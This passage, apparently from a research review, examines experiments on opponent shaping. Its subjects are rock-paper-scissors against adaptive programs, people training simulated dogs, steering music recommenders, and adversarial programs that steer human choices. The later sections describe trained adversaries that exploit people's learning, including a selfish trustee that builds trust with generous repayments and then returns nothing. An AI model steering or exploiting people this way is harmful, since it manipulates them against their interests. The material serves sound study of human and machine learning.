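Of the students who faced the two simplest programs, 17 of 21 and 22 of 26 came out ahead. Only 4 of 20 and 4 of 26 broke even or better against the two most successful programs. The average result ranged from a lead of about 50 wins for the students to a lead of about 50 for the program. If a third of the rounds are ties, a lead of 50 means winning 125 rounds and losing 75.

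The paper's title is harsher than its results, since people beat three of the eight programs. But they won by much less than they could have. Students' average lead over the program in the worked example, the first in the table, was less than a quarter of the 200 wins available.

Students also did better, at every level of complexity, when the program tracked what they played after its moves than when it tracked what they played after their own. Brockbank and Vul know of no clear explanation for this.

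### What people do against each other

The eight patterns came from an earlier study, *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (Brockbank and Vul, 2020), in which 58 pairs of students played each other for 300 rounds. The winner finished 19.26 wins ahead on average, compared with the 11.3 expected if everyone had chosen at random. The difference remained significant even without the most lopsided 30% of pairs.

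Brockbank and Vul conclude that many players were exploiting patterns in their opponent's moves. This is plausible, but a score can also be lopsided because one player's habit happens to beat the other's. If one player tends to repeat her moves and the other tends to play whatever beats her last move, he will win often without having learned anything about her.

The wins did not come in streaks, which might have appeared if players had often lured each other into a pattern and then exploited it for many rounds. Brockbank and Vul therefore think the winners were exploiting their opponents' stable tendencies. However, their test would miss a short trap like the one in the worked example, which gives only two certain wins at a time.

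Brockbank and Vul also calculated how far ahead a perfect opponent could have finished by exploiting each pattern in these games. For the eight patterns that the programs later used, this lead ranged from about 40 to 90 wins, far more than people managed against each other. The programs' actual leads in the 2021 experiment followed the same order almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.958. Brockbank and Vul take this to mean that people find it hardest to change the patterns they show most strongly.

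The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only eight points and the calculation finds patterns in the same 300 moves it scores. Even a player who chose at random would look exploitable, by about 15 wins with 3 counts. With 27 counts the figure rises to about 44, because more counts pick up more chance patterns. Both sets of figures would therefore tend to rise with the number of counts. The programs' actual wins aren't inflated this way, since a program had to predict each move before seeing it.

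### Fixed patterns are hard to spot too

*Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024) combines the experiment on adaptive programs with one on fixed programs. The manuscript appears as a chapter of Brockbank's dissertation, *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (2023). The adaptive half has the same number of students and the same test results as the 2021 paper, so it is the same experiment, not a replication.

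In the new half, 217 students each played 300 rounds against one of seven fixed programs. Each program followed its pattern 90% of the time, whatever the student did, so a student who knew the pattern could win about 90% of rounds, compared with a third by guessing.

| The program's next move depended on | Students' win rate |
|---|---|
| Its own last move, or the student's (four programs) | 59–67% |
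| Whether it had won, tied or lost (two programs) | 40% and 41% |
| Its last result and its last shift together (one program) | 34% |

Students learned the four simple patterns quickly. Against the two middle programs, they began to win more often than chance only in the last 100 rounds, and then mainly after ties. They had apparently learned only one part of the pattern.

This makes losing weaker evidence that people are bad at shaping. A player facing a fixed program only has to notice what it does. Students still failed as the pattern grew more complex, so they may also have lost to the complex adaptive programs because they didn't understand what the programs were doing. A player can't deliberately lead a program if she doesn't know which of her habits it is tracking.

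### What the students knew

Accounts differ on what the experimenters told the students. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* and wrote that participants knew the programs' strategies were fixed. If so, the instructions misled everyone who faced an adaptive program and gave them a good reason not to try steering it.

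In the manuscript, however, Brockbank explains that "fixed opponent" in the instructions meant the same opponent throughout the game, and that students learned nothing more about its identity. The 2021 paper also says that students received no information about the opponent's identity or strategy. The experimenters' account is more likely to be right, although a student could easily have read "fixed opponent" the way Wang and colleagues did.

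Nobody told the students playing rock-paper-scissors that their opponent was learning from their moves. They had to discover this before they could think about leading the opponent, and some may never have considered the possibility. Participants in the duopoly at least knew that they faced a computer following an algorithm.

### Did the winners have a plan?

A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any of the simple programs, so the students who reliably beat them must have done more than hide their patterns. Their moves must have been related to the programs' predictions, though the students need not have known why they were winning.

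Suppose a player keeps making the same shift until it loses, and then goes on to the next in the order up, stay, down. Against the program in the worked example she would finish about 165 wins ahead on average, without ever thinking about what it predicts. Whenever she changes to a new shift, the program goes on predicting the old one until the new one has caught up in the counts, and she wins every round in between. She even does better than the player who knows the rule and makes the best reply each round. (Going through the shifts in the opposite order brings ties and losses, but someone who tried both would soon find out which works.)

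Brockbank used simulations to look for the students' method. He simulated 1,000 players who always made the same shift from their own last move, against the program that tracked shifts from its own last move. About 36% of them won steadily, finishing 40 to 80 wins ahead. Most of the others broke even, and roughly 10% lost every round. For example, a player who always plays rock can get stuck losing to a program that always answers with paper.

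Real students showed stronger habits of this kind against that program than against the one that tracked shifts from their own last move (p = 0.04). Since the habit only sometimes helps, Brockbank argues that students must have kept it up only when it worked. This is a sensible reading, but simple trial and error would also lead students to keep what works and drop what doesn't. The comparison has another weakness, because the second program beat exactly this habit, so students who merely stopped doing what lost would show the same difference.

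Brockbank could not explain how the students beat the second program, the one in the worked example. Simulated players who always reacted to its last move in the same way gained almost nothing at best. The students may have used a routine like the one above, holding each shift for a while. Brockbank's measure would not reveal such a routine, because it tests whether a player favours one shift over the whole game, and the routine uses all three about equally.

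Wang and colleagues' reanalysis also suggests that students had little foresight. They used an automated search to find short computer programs that predict people's moves in these games. The simplest program that predicted well tracks how well each move has worked after each combination of the two players' last moves, and how often the opponent has chosen each move. It doesn't represent the opponent as learning about the player, so Wang and colleagues class people as level-1 players, who model the opponent but assume that it doesn't model them.

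A level-1 player would not set a trap on purpose. But Wang and colleagues present these programs only as hypotheses about how people decide. The model also describes the average player, pooling games against fixed and adaptive opponents, so it could miss a minority who understood that they were being tracked.

A better test would look for players who give up a safe choice in order to lead the program. In round 7 of the worked example, such a player takes an even gamble, while one who only predicts the program makes the safe choice. Brockbank and Vul have published their data, so researchers could check whether the winners took such gambles more often than we would expect from habit.

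### Memory, ideas and effort

Limited memory is the most obvious explanation for the losses. Brockbank and Vul ranked the programs by how many counts they kept, and that ranking matched the results well. Most people surely can't keep 27 running counts in their heads over 300 rounds.

But how much the program remembers is a poor guide to how much its opponent needs to remember. A student with no memory could have broken even against the most complex program by rolling a die before each round. The students lost because their moves were predictable, and people find it hard to be random even when they try. This weakness is different from being unable to steer how an opponent learns.

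To lead the program, a player needs memory but also needs to know what to remember. Brockbank and Vul acknowledge that people may struggle to work with a complicated pattern, not to store it. They suggest keeping the program's strategy visible on screen throughout the game, so that players would not have to discover or remember it. They did not run this version, but it would be the most useful follow-up for the question of shaping. If people still lost when they could see exactly how the program predicted them, the losses could not be explained by players forgetting the strategy or not knowing it.

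The closest thing to such a test, *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025), used a language model in place of people. The model-based agent succeeded and failed against these opponents in much the same way as the students. When the researchers described the strategies to it in words, it beat six of the seven fixed programs in over 80% of rounds. They suggest that the main difficulty is coming up with the right hypothesis. This is a good reason to run the experiment on people, but a language model may fail for different reasons than a student does, and the result concerns spotting fixed patterns, not leading a learner.

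The students also had little reason to think hard, since they received course credit for taking part and apparently had no incentive to win beyond the score on the screen. In the experiment with fixed programs, an average game took 691 seconds, or 2.3 seconds a round, including the time spent looking at the result. In the games with adaptive programs, students' reports of how hard they had tried didn't differ significantly between programs, so differences in effort probably don't explain why they beat some programs and lost to others. But they might have done better against all of them with money at stake.

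### Practice and individual skill

The students might overcome some of their limits with practice. They needed about 200 rounds to start winning more often than chance against the two fixed programs of middle complexity, so a second session might have brought further gains. They showed no improvement at any point in the 300 rounds against the most complex fixed program. None of the students came back for another game, unlike the internet players in the duopoly.

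Feedback about one's own patterns also seems to help. Brockbank and Vul describe a 1986 experiment by Neuringer in which people tried to generate random sequences and were repeatedly shown how they fell short on several statistical measures. Eventually their sequences were indistinguishable from a computer's on those measures. So people can get rid of a pattern once someone points it out. The students playing against the complex programs got no such feedback, which would have helped them stop losing but not necessarily win.

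Individual results against the same program varied considerably, and Brockbank and Vul suggest that people may have used different methods. The eight students who at least broke even against the two strongest programs may have understood something the others didn't, or they may have been lucky or unusually erratic, but one game per person is not enough to tell. The participants were ordinary students, and Wang and colleagues expect expert players to model their opponents in more sophisticated ways.

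## How well do people train a learner with rewards, punishments and choices?

The students who played rock-paper-scissors may not have realised that their opponent was learning from them. Someone who trains a dog or raises a child knows that she faces a learner and is trying to change it, so if she fails, it isn't because she didn't try. Psychologists have studied this kind of teaching by asking people to train simulated dogs, whose learning rules the experimenters wrote. Other researchers have studied how people train a music service or a bargaining program through their choices.

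### How praise can send a learner in circles

Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk up the garden path and into the house. She praises each step towards the house and ignores any step back. When the dog goes in, she gives it a biscuit and training ends for the day. Suppose praise is worth 0.5 to the dog and a biscuit is worth 1.

A reward-maximising learner picks the action that brings it the most reward in the long run, counting later rewards for less. An action that earns f now is worth

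Q = f + γf<sub>1</sub> + γ²f<sub>2</sub> + …,

where f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub> and so on are the rewards that follow if the dog goes on acting as profitably as it can. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a higher γ means a more patient dog.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the dog is on the last tile before the door. Going in is worth 1. If the dog instead keeps stepping back and then forward again for praise, it earns 0.5 on every second step. Repeating this forever is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.37, so the dog never goes in. This is a positive cycle, a series of moves that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain.

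| The owner's feedback | Value of going in | Value of pacing back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| Praises steps forward, ignores steps back | 1 | 2.37 |
| Praises steps forward, scolds steps back (−0.5) | 1 | −0.26 |
| Rewards only going in | 1 | 0 |

She can break the cycle by scolding the dog for stepping back or by rewarding it only at the door. If the dog is impatient enough, with γ below about 0.78, it goes straight in even under the first scheme.

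The first scheme works well on a learner that takes feedback as a message about what the owner wants. This learner considers each possible target behaviour π and updates its probability after every piece of feedback:

P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) × Π<sub>i</sub> P(f<sub>i</sub> | s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>, π).

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the feedback the dog received for taking action a<sub>i</sub> in position s<sub>i</sub>. Suppose the dog thinks its owner is equally likely to want it to go forward or back, and that she praises 90% of right moves and 10% of wrong ones. If she praises a step forward once, the dog's probability that she wants it to go forward rises to 90%, and if she praises it again, to 99%. More praise would only confirm what the dog already believes, so it has no reason to go back to earn more.

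### What people praise

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used positive cycles to find out which kind of learner people have in mind. The dog started in the bottom left corner of a garden of three by three tiles, and the correct route to the house in the top right was up, up, right, right. The other four tiles were flowerbeds. People responded to each move on a scale with a mild shock at −1, scolding at −0.5, nothing at 0, praise at 0.5 and a few treats at 1.

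In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog. The researchers then searched the feedback for positive cycles, which are loops that would give a reward-maximising dog a net gain. When a loop mixed scolding and praise, the researchers used people's own answers about which mixtures a dog would like. The feedback of 36 of the 39 people contained at least one positive cycle. The longest loop, up the path and back to the start through the flowerbeds, gave the dog 1.20 on average, more than it could get for any single move.

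Whether feedback was physical or verbal made no detectable difference to how many people produced cycles. The original scale mixed the two, and people might treat a shock as an incentive but a scolding as a message, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half could use only physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and half only words. Cycles appeared for 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

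People gave different kinds of feedback. About 15 of the original 39 rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, as a teacher would with the second kind of learner. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. Most of these 16 understood the task, since only five left out the house when they described the goal beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that this group may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first. Their feedback would keep a reward-maximising dog walking up and down the path, and it doesn't closely match the researchers' idea of communication either.

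### Do teachers withdraw their praise?

A trainer who thinks in terms of incentives might praise each step at first and then stop once the dog has learned it. In the next experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did. It performed perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the long loop on day eight, for which it still received 0.67 on average.

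In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The loop then earned it only 0.19, not significantly different from zero. But the correct steps before the last one still earned an average of about 0.43, nearly a full word of praise. So people withdraw rewards slowly, and perhaps only because they get used to the dog doing well.

These teachers also overestimated their influence. All 37 people in the shorter version rated their own training above 4 on a seven-point scale, and none called the dog completely unresponsive, although nothing they did had affected it. Their ratings of how well the dog was doing closely followed its true ability (the average correlation was 0.95), but they wrongly credited themselves with its improvement.

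### Training dogs that respond

In the last set of experiments, Ho and colleagues tested whether people could train a dog that really learned from them. They ran three versions with 180 people each. Each person trained one dog for ten days of up to ten steps each, and was promised a bonus that depended on how well the dog did alone afterwards. Of the six learning rules, two treated feedback as a message and four maximised reward.

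The researchers first used simulated teachers to check that the task was possible. A simulated teacher that rewarded only entering by the path, and punished mistakes, could train all six learners. A simulated teacher that rewarded every correct step succeeded mainly with the two learners that treated feedback as a message.

The human teachers got results like those of the second simulated teacher. They easily taught the whole task to the learners that took feedback as a message. They taught the reward-maximising dogs to stay on the path, but often could not get them into the house, because the dogs earned more by collecting praise outside. The better a dog was at maximising reward, the worse people did with it. In all three versions, people did worse with dogs that planned ahead than with dogs that slowly built up habits.

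People did not adapt their praise even though they could see the dog pacing outside the door. Reward-maximising dogs got about as much praise for the early steps as the other dogs. In the first version, people praised dogs that planned ahead slightly more than dogs that learned by habit.

Two further versions of the experiment ruled out some explanations for these mistakes. The dogs in the original version made a random move a fifth of the time, which might have hidden what they had learned, but people made the same mistakes when the dogs made no random moves. People also made them when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

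This is direct evidence of failure, since the researchers measured what the dogs learned and the teachers were clearly trying. But nobody suggested to the teachers that the dog might exploit their praise, and they had at most 100 moves to work out that it was doing so, whereas the owner of a real dog would have months.

### A message, or a reward for a short-sighted dog?

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate, not to reinforce. Their experiments provide stronger evidence against reinforcement than for communication. A teacher who praises a dog's every step might be sending it messages, or she might be giving it incentives because she assumes it cares only about the next reward. In his thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho points out that a learner who treats feedback as messages and one who maximises reward behave alike when the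 reward-maximiser doesn't care about future feedback.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) varied the dog's patience. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier experiments. Their garden was a row of four tiles with the door at the right-hand end. The dog started next to the door, and the teacher had to train it to prefer moving toward the door from every tile.

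The task is harder than it sounds because a dog that walks straight to the door never visits the other tiles, so it can't learn what to do there. The teacher first has to deliberately reward the dog for the wrong move, walking away from the door, and then get it to turn round. Similarly, the leader in the duopoly has to accept a poor profit before her rival cuts back.

The analysis covered 305 people, who each trained three dogs with up to 40 moves per dog. A display showed the dog's current preferences and how they would change as the person moved the feedback slider. People could therefore see what the dog had learned, but they did not know its learning rule.

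| Dog's learning rule | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward, γ = 0 | 56% |
| Maximises reward, γ = 0.1 | 51% |
| Maximises reward, γ = 0.45 | 42% |
| Maximises reward, γ = 0.9 | 28% |
| Takes feedback as a message | 35% |

An ideal teacher trained every dog in an average of 11 moves, while people who succeeded needed 17 to 19. People did significantly better with the dog that ignored the future than with the most patient dog or the one that took feedback as a message. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect learners to be short-sighted.

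Chuang and colleagues also consider this result inconsistent with Ho and colleagues' finding that learners that took feedback as a message were easier to train. The two results are easier to reconcile than this suggests. The reward-maximising dogs in the earlier experiments were patient enough to exploit cycles, and Chuang and colleagues also found that people did badly with a patient dog. The poor result with the dog that took feedback as a message is new, and the task probably explains it.

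If the teacher praises this dog three times for going left from a certain tile, it becomes 82% sure that left is correct. One scolding lowers this only to 73%, and it takes four in total to change the dog's mind. A reward-maximising dog with γ at 0 gives the latest feedback 90% of the weight, so it changes its mind after a single scolding. A learner that looks for a lasting message is therefore at a disadvantage when the teacher first has to teach it something false.

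Chuang and colleagues also prove that an ideal teacher needs the same number of moves for every dog in the experiment. They infer that the differences in success came solely from people's assumptions about the dogs. But the proof allows rewards of any size, while the slider in the experiment limited them to between -1 and 1.

This limit matters with a patient dog. If a dog with γ at 0.9 has twice received the full reward for heading left on the leftmost tile, it values being there at 1.72. Even the harshest punishment for stepping onto that tile leaves the step worth −1 + 0.9 × 1.72 = 0.55, so the dog still wants to go there. The ideal teacher avoids this problem by using the smallest rewards that work. A person who starts with generous rewards makes the same mistake with every dog, but the mistake does more harm with a patient one.

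The two studies suggest that people teach well when the learner takes each piece of feedback at face value, but badly when it also considers what feedback will come later. This fits the results in earlier sections, where people had some success in steering the best-responding firm in the duopoly and the responsive team in the offers game, both of which reacted to the player's last move without looking ahead.

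### Would a human learner understand?

Praising every step makes sense if the learner takes praise as a message rather than only as a reward. Ho and colleagues argue that children and dogs probably do, because both are good at maximising rewards, and people's usual way of teaching would hardly work on them if they treated praise only as a reward.

Ho and colleagues cite work on learning programs that treat human feedback as a signal of what the teacher wants, which people found easier to train. Another solution is to make the program short-sighted, which prevents positive cycles but also stops the program from applying what it has learned to later steps. Even people who understand reinforcement learning often create these cycles by accident.

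Ho and colleagues describe related evidence that people read feedback as more than a reward, although they did not test human learners themselves. In Meyer's experiments, people took praise well and criticism badly when they thought a teacher didn't know their ability, but reacted the opposite way when they thought the teacher did, presumably because praise for an easy task suggests low expectations. A learner who only added up rewards would prefer praise in both cases. These experiments measured how people felt and how able they seemed, not whether they learned a task.

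In experiments by Gollwitzer and others, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that he understood why he had been punished. This supports the idea that people punish partly to send a message, which the dog experiments alone can't establish.

A more direct test would put a person in the dog's place and pay her for each word of praise. She might understand that the teacher wanted her to go into the house, but keep walking up and down outside it to earn more. Teaching by signalling depends on the learner caring about the teacher's wishes as well as understanding them. Children often care, but a rival in a duopoly has no reason to, so signalling will have little influence on him.

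### Training a music service

People also train algorithms without giving rewards. A streaming service picks songs based on what a listener has liked, skipped or played to the end, so each of these choices affects what she hears later.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether listeners take this into account, and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's musical tastes. Everyone listened for a five-minute warm-up and then a second five-minute session. Before the second session, a third of the people read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest received no such information.

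People who had read about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. The listening-time group rated about three fewer songs than people who had received no information, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. They had apparently concluded that ratings mattered less. The likes-and-dislikes group might have taken their message as a request to rate more songs, but that wouldn't explain why the listening-time group rated fewer.

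Expecting recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. Cen and colleagues suggest that people were giving up some enjoyment to show the algorithm more of their taste. The increase in songs rated was larger among frequent users of music services (4.7) than among others (1.5), as we would expect if people make more effort when good recommendations matter to them.

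One result fits this account less well. If listeners want to improve their recommendations, they should respond more strongly to news about what the algorithm tracks when they expect to receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. People who expected no recommendations adjusted their ratings about as much, perhaps out of habit from services such as Spotify or to help the researchers.

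The experiment therefore gives good indirect evidence that listeners tried to steer their recommendations, but it did not measure whether they succeeded. The player chose songs at random during both sessions to make everyone's choices comparable, so nothing a listener did could change what came next. Cen and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour gets people better recommendations.

The effort was also small. Rating a song takes one click, and a listener who gives honest ratings more often is helping an algorithm designed to learn what she likes. The better examples of shaping come from the survey afterwards. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed so the service wouldn't play too many of the same kind. These people sent a false signal to influence what the algorithm would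 do later, as the dog trainer must when she rewards the wrong move.

Cen and colleagues estimate that about 47% of participants do something of this kind in everyday life. The figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions, and the share varied widely between them (standard deviation 19 percentage points). It also relies on participants' own reports, and the question gave them examples of such behaviour.

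### Training a bargaining program

Listeners have little to lose by clicking on a song. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho (not the Ho of the dog experiments) and Kool studied training that can cost people money. In five experiments, participants played the ultimatum game, which has the same rules as a single round of the offers game. They responded to proposals from other people or from an AI, and some knew that their choices would train an AI to make proposals.

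Treiman and colleagues report that people changed their behaviour to teach the AI the routines they wanted. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a statement from the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis. Participants who believed they were training the AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them a few dollars.

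This is a real sacrifice, and people made it more often when they thought a learner would see their choices. Players in the offers game made the same kind of sacrifice, and the results of that game also show how much the proposals improved. The results here show only how people changed their own play.

It is also unclear what people were trying to achieve, because the researchers did not ask about their motives or strategies, according to WashU. Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about the future at all, and that the experiment may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair. Someone who learns that an AI will copy her might reject unfair offers because she wants to set a good example or feels watched, even if she doesn't expect better offers herself.

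WashU also reports that people kept up the new behaviour after hearing that their choices no longer trained the AI. The researchers see this as a possible sign of habit formation. This persistence makes it harder to tell whether people were deliberately shaping the AI, because someone who rejected low offers only to teach it would have gone back to taking the money.

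## How well can algorithms steer people's learning?

Researchers have also reversed the roles, so that a program steers and a person learns. Such an experiment can show that people are steerable. It can show that programs steer better than people only if it also tests people in the program's role, with the same learners and the same information. Very few experiments include this comparison.

### A simulated person to practise on

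Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, describe a general method for steering people. They first collect choices from people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from what has happened so far. This network serves as a simulated person.

Next, they train a second program, the "adversary", against the simulated person. In each round the adversary sets the next reward or the next picture on the screen, and it scores when the simulated person does what the experimenters want. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than real participants could complete.

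Finally, the experimenters test the adversary on new people. The network now tracks the real person's choices instead of making its own. It keeps a running summary of her experience, which the adversary uses to decide what she sees next.

LOLA also predicts how the other player will learn, but it calculates the learning step from a formula. The adversary instead uses a simulation, which requires enough recorded choices to build well.

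### Fifty rewards and two squares

In the first task, a person repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. After each choice she saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary's goal was to make her choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It couldn't reward only the target, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

But a person sees only the outcome for the square she picks. The adversary can therefore use up a reward without her noticing by assigning it to the other square when she is about to pick the target.

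For example, suppose she is 90% likely to pick the target on half of 100 trials and 50% likely on the rest, so that she picks it 70 times on average. If the rewards fall at random, both squares pay off 25% of the time she picks them. If the adversary places all 50 rewards on the trials where she is 90% likely to pick the target, the squares look very different to her:

| | Target square | Other square |
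|---|---|---|
| Rewards assigned | 25 | 25 |
| Times she picks it | 70 | 30 |
| Rewards she gets, random timing | 17.5 (25%) | 7.5 (25%) |
| Rewards she gets, chosen timing | 22.5 (32%) | 2.5 (8%) |

In simulations, the adversary typically began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it only occasionally and used up the other square's rewards while the person was choosing the target and could not see them. When the person strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. After trying the other square without success, the person usually returned to the target on the next trial, and the adversary exploited this by placing a reward on the other square on that trial.

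Dezfouli and colleagues built the simulated person from the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those 157 people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference (p < 0.001). The simulated person had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so the adversary was somewhat less effective on real people. One possible reason is that the two groups of people came from different populations.

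This is good evidence that a program can steer how people learn. The adversary changed what people came to prefer, even though both sides had the same number of rewards. But the experimenters did not ask anyone to place the 50 rewards by hand. A person might have thought to start with a run of rewards on the target, and we don't know how much of the 20-point shift that alone would produce.

### Knowing the learner, and the choice-engineering competition

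Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against simulated players that used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning rule. It got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time. When the researchers swapped the adversaries, most of the effect disappeared. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners got the simulated person to choose it 58.1% of the time.

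So the adversary's strategy does not work on every learner. A program needs information about how its learner learns, just as the dog trainers in the previous section did, and the adversary's information came from the recorded choices of hundreds of people. A person steering a stranger has no comparable data, so even a direct contest between a person and a program would partly measure who had more data.

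The task comes from Dan and Loewenstein, who work on "choice engineering", the use of formal models to design rewards that steer people's choices. They had steered Q-learners about as well as the adversary did, but knew the learning rule in advance.

Their choice-engineering competition compared reward schedules built from formal models with schedules built from intuition. The intuitive schedules relied on human judgement to steer learners, which makes the competition more relevant here than an experiment with only a program. People designed both kinds of schedule, since someone has to choose a formal model and decide how to use it. A win for the formal models would therefore not mean that machines beat people. Drawing up a reward schedule for strangers also does not test how well someone reacts to a particular learner as the game goes on.

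### Errors and investments

Dezfouli and colleagues tried the method on two more tasks. In one, people saw 350 pictures and had to press the space bar for a common type (90% of the pictures) but not for a rare type. The adversary could change only the order of the pictures and received no information about the person's responses. It moved more of the rare pictures towards the end, where people made more mistakes. It also kept them spread out, presumably because people would have stayed alert through a dense cluster.

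The 139 people who saw this order made 11.7 errors on average, about 23% more than the average of 9.5 among the 770 people who saw a random order (p < 0.001). The experimenters excluded anyone with 32 or more errors from both groups, which may hide part of the effect. The adversary mostly exploited lapses of attention rather than changing what people learned, so this result provides little evidence about opponent shaping.

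The other task, a ten-round trust game, is closer to the games in earlier sections. In each round an investor gets 20 units and can send any part of it to a trustee. The amount triples on the way, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to equalise the two players' total earnings. The fair adversary shows that steering need not be hostile. If the investor sends x units, she keeps 20 − x and the trustee receives 3x. When x is below 5, the investor has more than the trustee even if the trustee returns nothing. When x is 10, the trustee can return 10 of its 30 units, leaving both with 20. So when investments are low, the fair adversary, playing the trustee, has to get the investor to send more before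 it can equalise earnings. It did this by making generous repayments in the early rounds.

The selfish adversary also began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Economists call this strategic teaching.

Both adversaries achieved their goals better than a trustee who repaid at random (p < 0.001 for both). The selfish one earned more from its 209 investors than the random trustee earned from 232, and the fair one ended with a smaller gap between its own earnings and those of its 155 investors.

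Comparison with a random trustee is a weak test of the selfish adversary, because a random trustee returns half of what it receives on average. If investors always sent 10 units, the random trustee would keep 15 a round, while a trustee who always returned a quarter would keep 22.5 without steering anyone. Comparing the adversary with such a simple rule, or with human trustees who wanted to earn as much as possible, would be more informative, but the experiment did neither.

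### A cursor and a hidden opponent

A program can also steer people without a model of how they learn. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had people play a continuous game against a machine. The player moved a cursor to a position h between −1 and 1 and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar showed her cost, which also depended on a number m that the machine set and she couldn't see:

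- Her cost: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125
- The machine's cost: m²/2 + h² − hm

The machine's best reply to any position is m = h. Chasnov and colleagues chose the formulas so that the possible outcomes of the game would lie at different positions. The costs below follow from the formulas:

| Outcome | h | m | Her cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
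| Stackelberg outcome with the person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly anticipates the other's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

They ran three experiments with 20 people each, and the machine adapted differently in each one.

The first experiment varied how quickly the machine adapted. At every step, the machine moved m a fraction α of the way towards h. When α was 0, m stayed at −0.2 and people settled around the Nash equilibrium. When α was 1, the machine copied their position immediately and they settled around the Stackelberg outcome.

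This shift helped the person and made no difference to the machine. In effect, people led the machine, as the successful players led the best-responding firm in the duopoly. They didn't need insight to do this, because the bar's length already reflected the machine's reaction. Someone who just tried positions and stayed where the bar was shortest would end up in the leader's position.

**Estimating her reactions.** In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule that set m according to h. It played each rule twice, the second time with a small constant added to m, and measured how far her cursor moved in response. It then chose the rule that would be best if she kept reacting that way. But she adapted to the new rule too, and after ten rounds both sides' rules had moved towards the third outcome in the table.

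This helped the person at the machine's expense. The machine's estimates of her reactions were accurate, but each new rule was a best reply to reactions that then changed. (The change in the rules was statistically significant, but the change in the positions was not.)

In the third experiment, the machine used rules of the form m = Lh. It tried one value of L for 20 seconds and a slightly different value for another 20, and compared its own costs under the two. It then moved L in the direction that lowered those costs, without ever estimating what the participant wanted.

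This works because L determines which position minimizes her cost. Under such a rule, her cost is a constant, plus (2/15 − 22L/75)h, plus a positive multiple of h². At the starting value of L = 1, the middle term is −0.16h, so she lowers her cost by moving right, up to 0.2. At L = 5/11, the middle term is zero, so her best position is 0, where the machine's cost is also lowest.

People's positions moved from the Stackelberg outcome towards the machine's optimum, and the change was statistically significant. After ten rounds, the machine's costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, although L had not quite reached its target. With 20 people, this doesn't prove that the costs reached their minimum.

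This is a clear case of a machine choosing its behavior to affect how someone else adapts. If people stay at 0, an observer would see no sacrifice, because m = 0 is also the machine's best reply. The machine gives something up only when a person moves away from 0, because it then follows her less than halfway, whereas its best reply would be to follow her all the way.

The person's cost was 0.096, which was worse than the 0.080 she would have had as leader but much better than the 0.144 she would have had at the Nash equilibrium. Most of the machine's advantage came at the expense of the leader's position that its own quick reactions had given her.

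The contest was also uneven because the machine could observe the participant's position, but the participant couldn't see the machine's action or cost. The experimenters flipped left and right at random between trials to stop people from memorising good positions, and paid everyone a flat $2. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person who reasoned about rules as the machine did could reduce its advantage. They did not give any participant the machine's role of choosing a rule and watching how another player adapted to it.

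The data date from 2020, and the experiments appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025, in a later version by Chasnov and colleagues.

### Slower machines and more information

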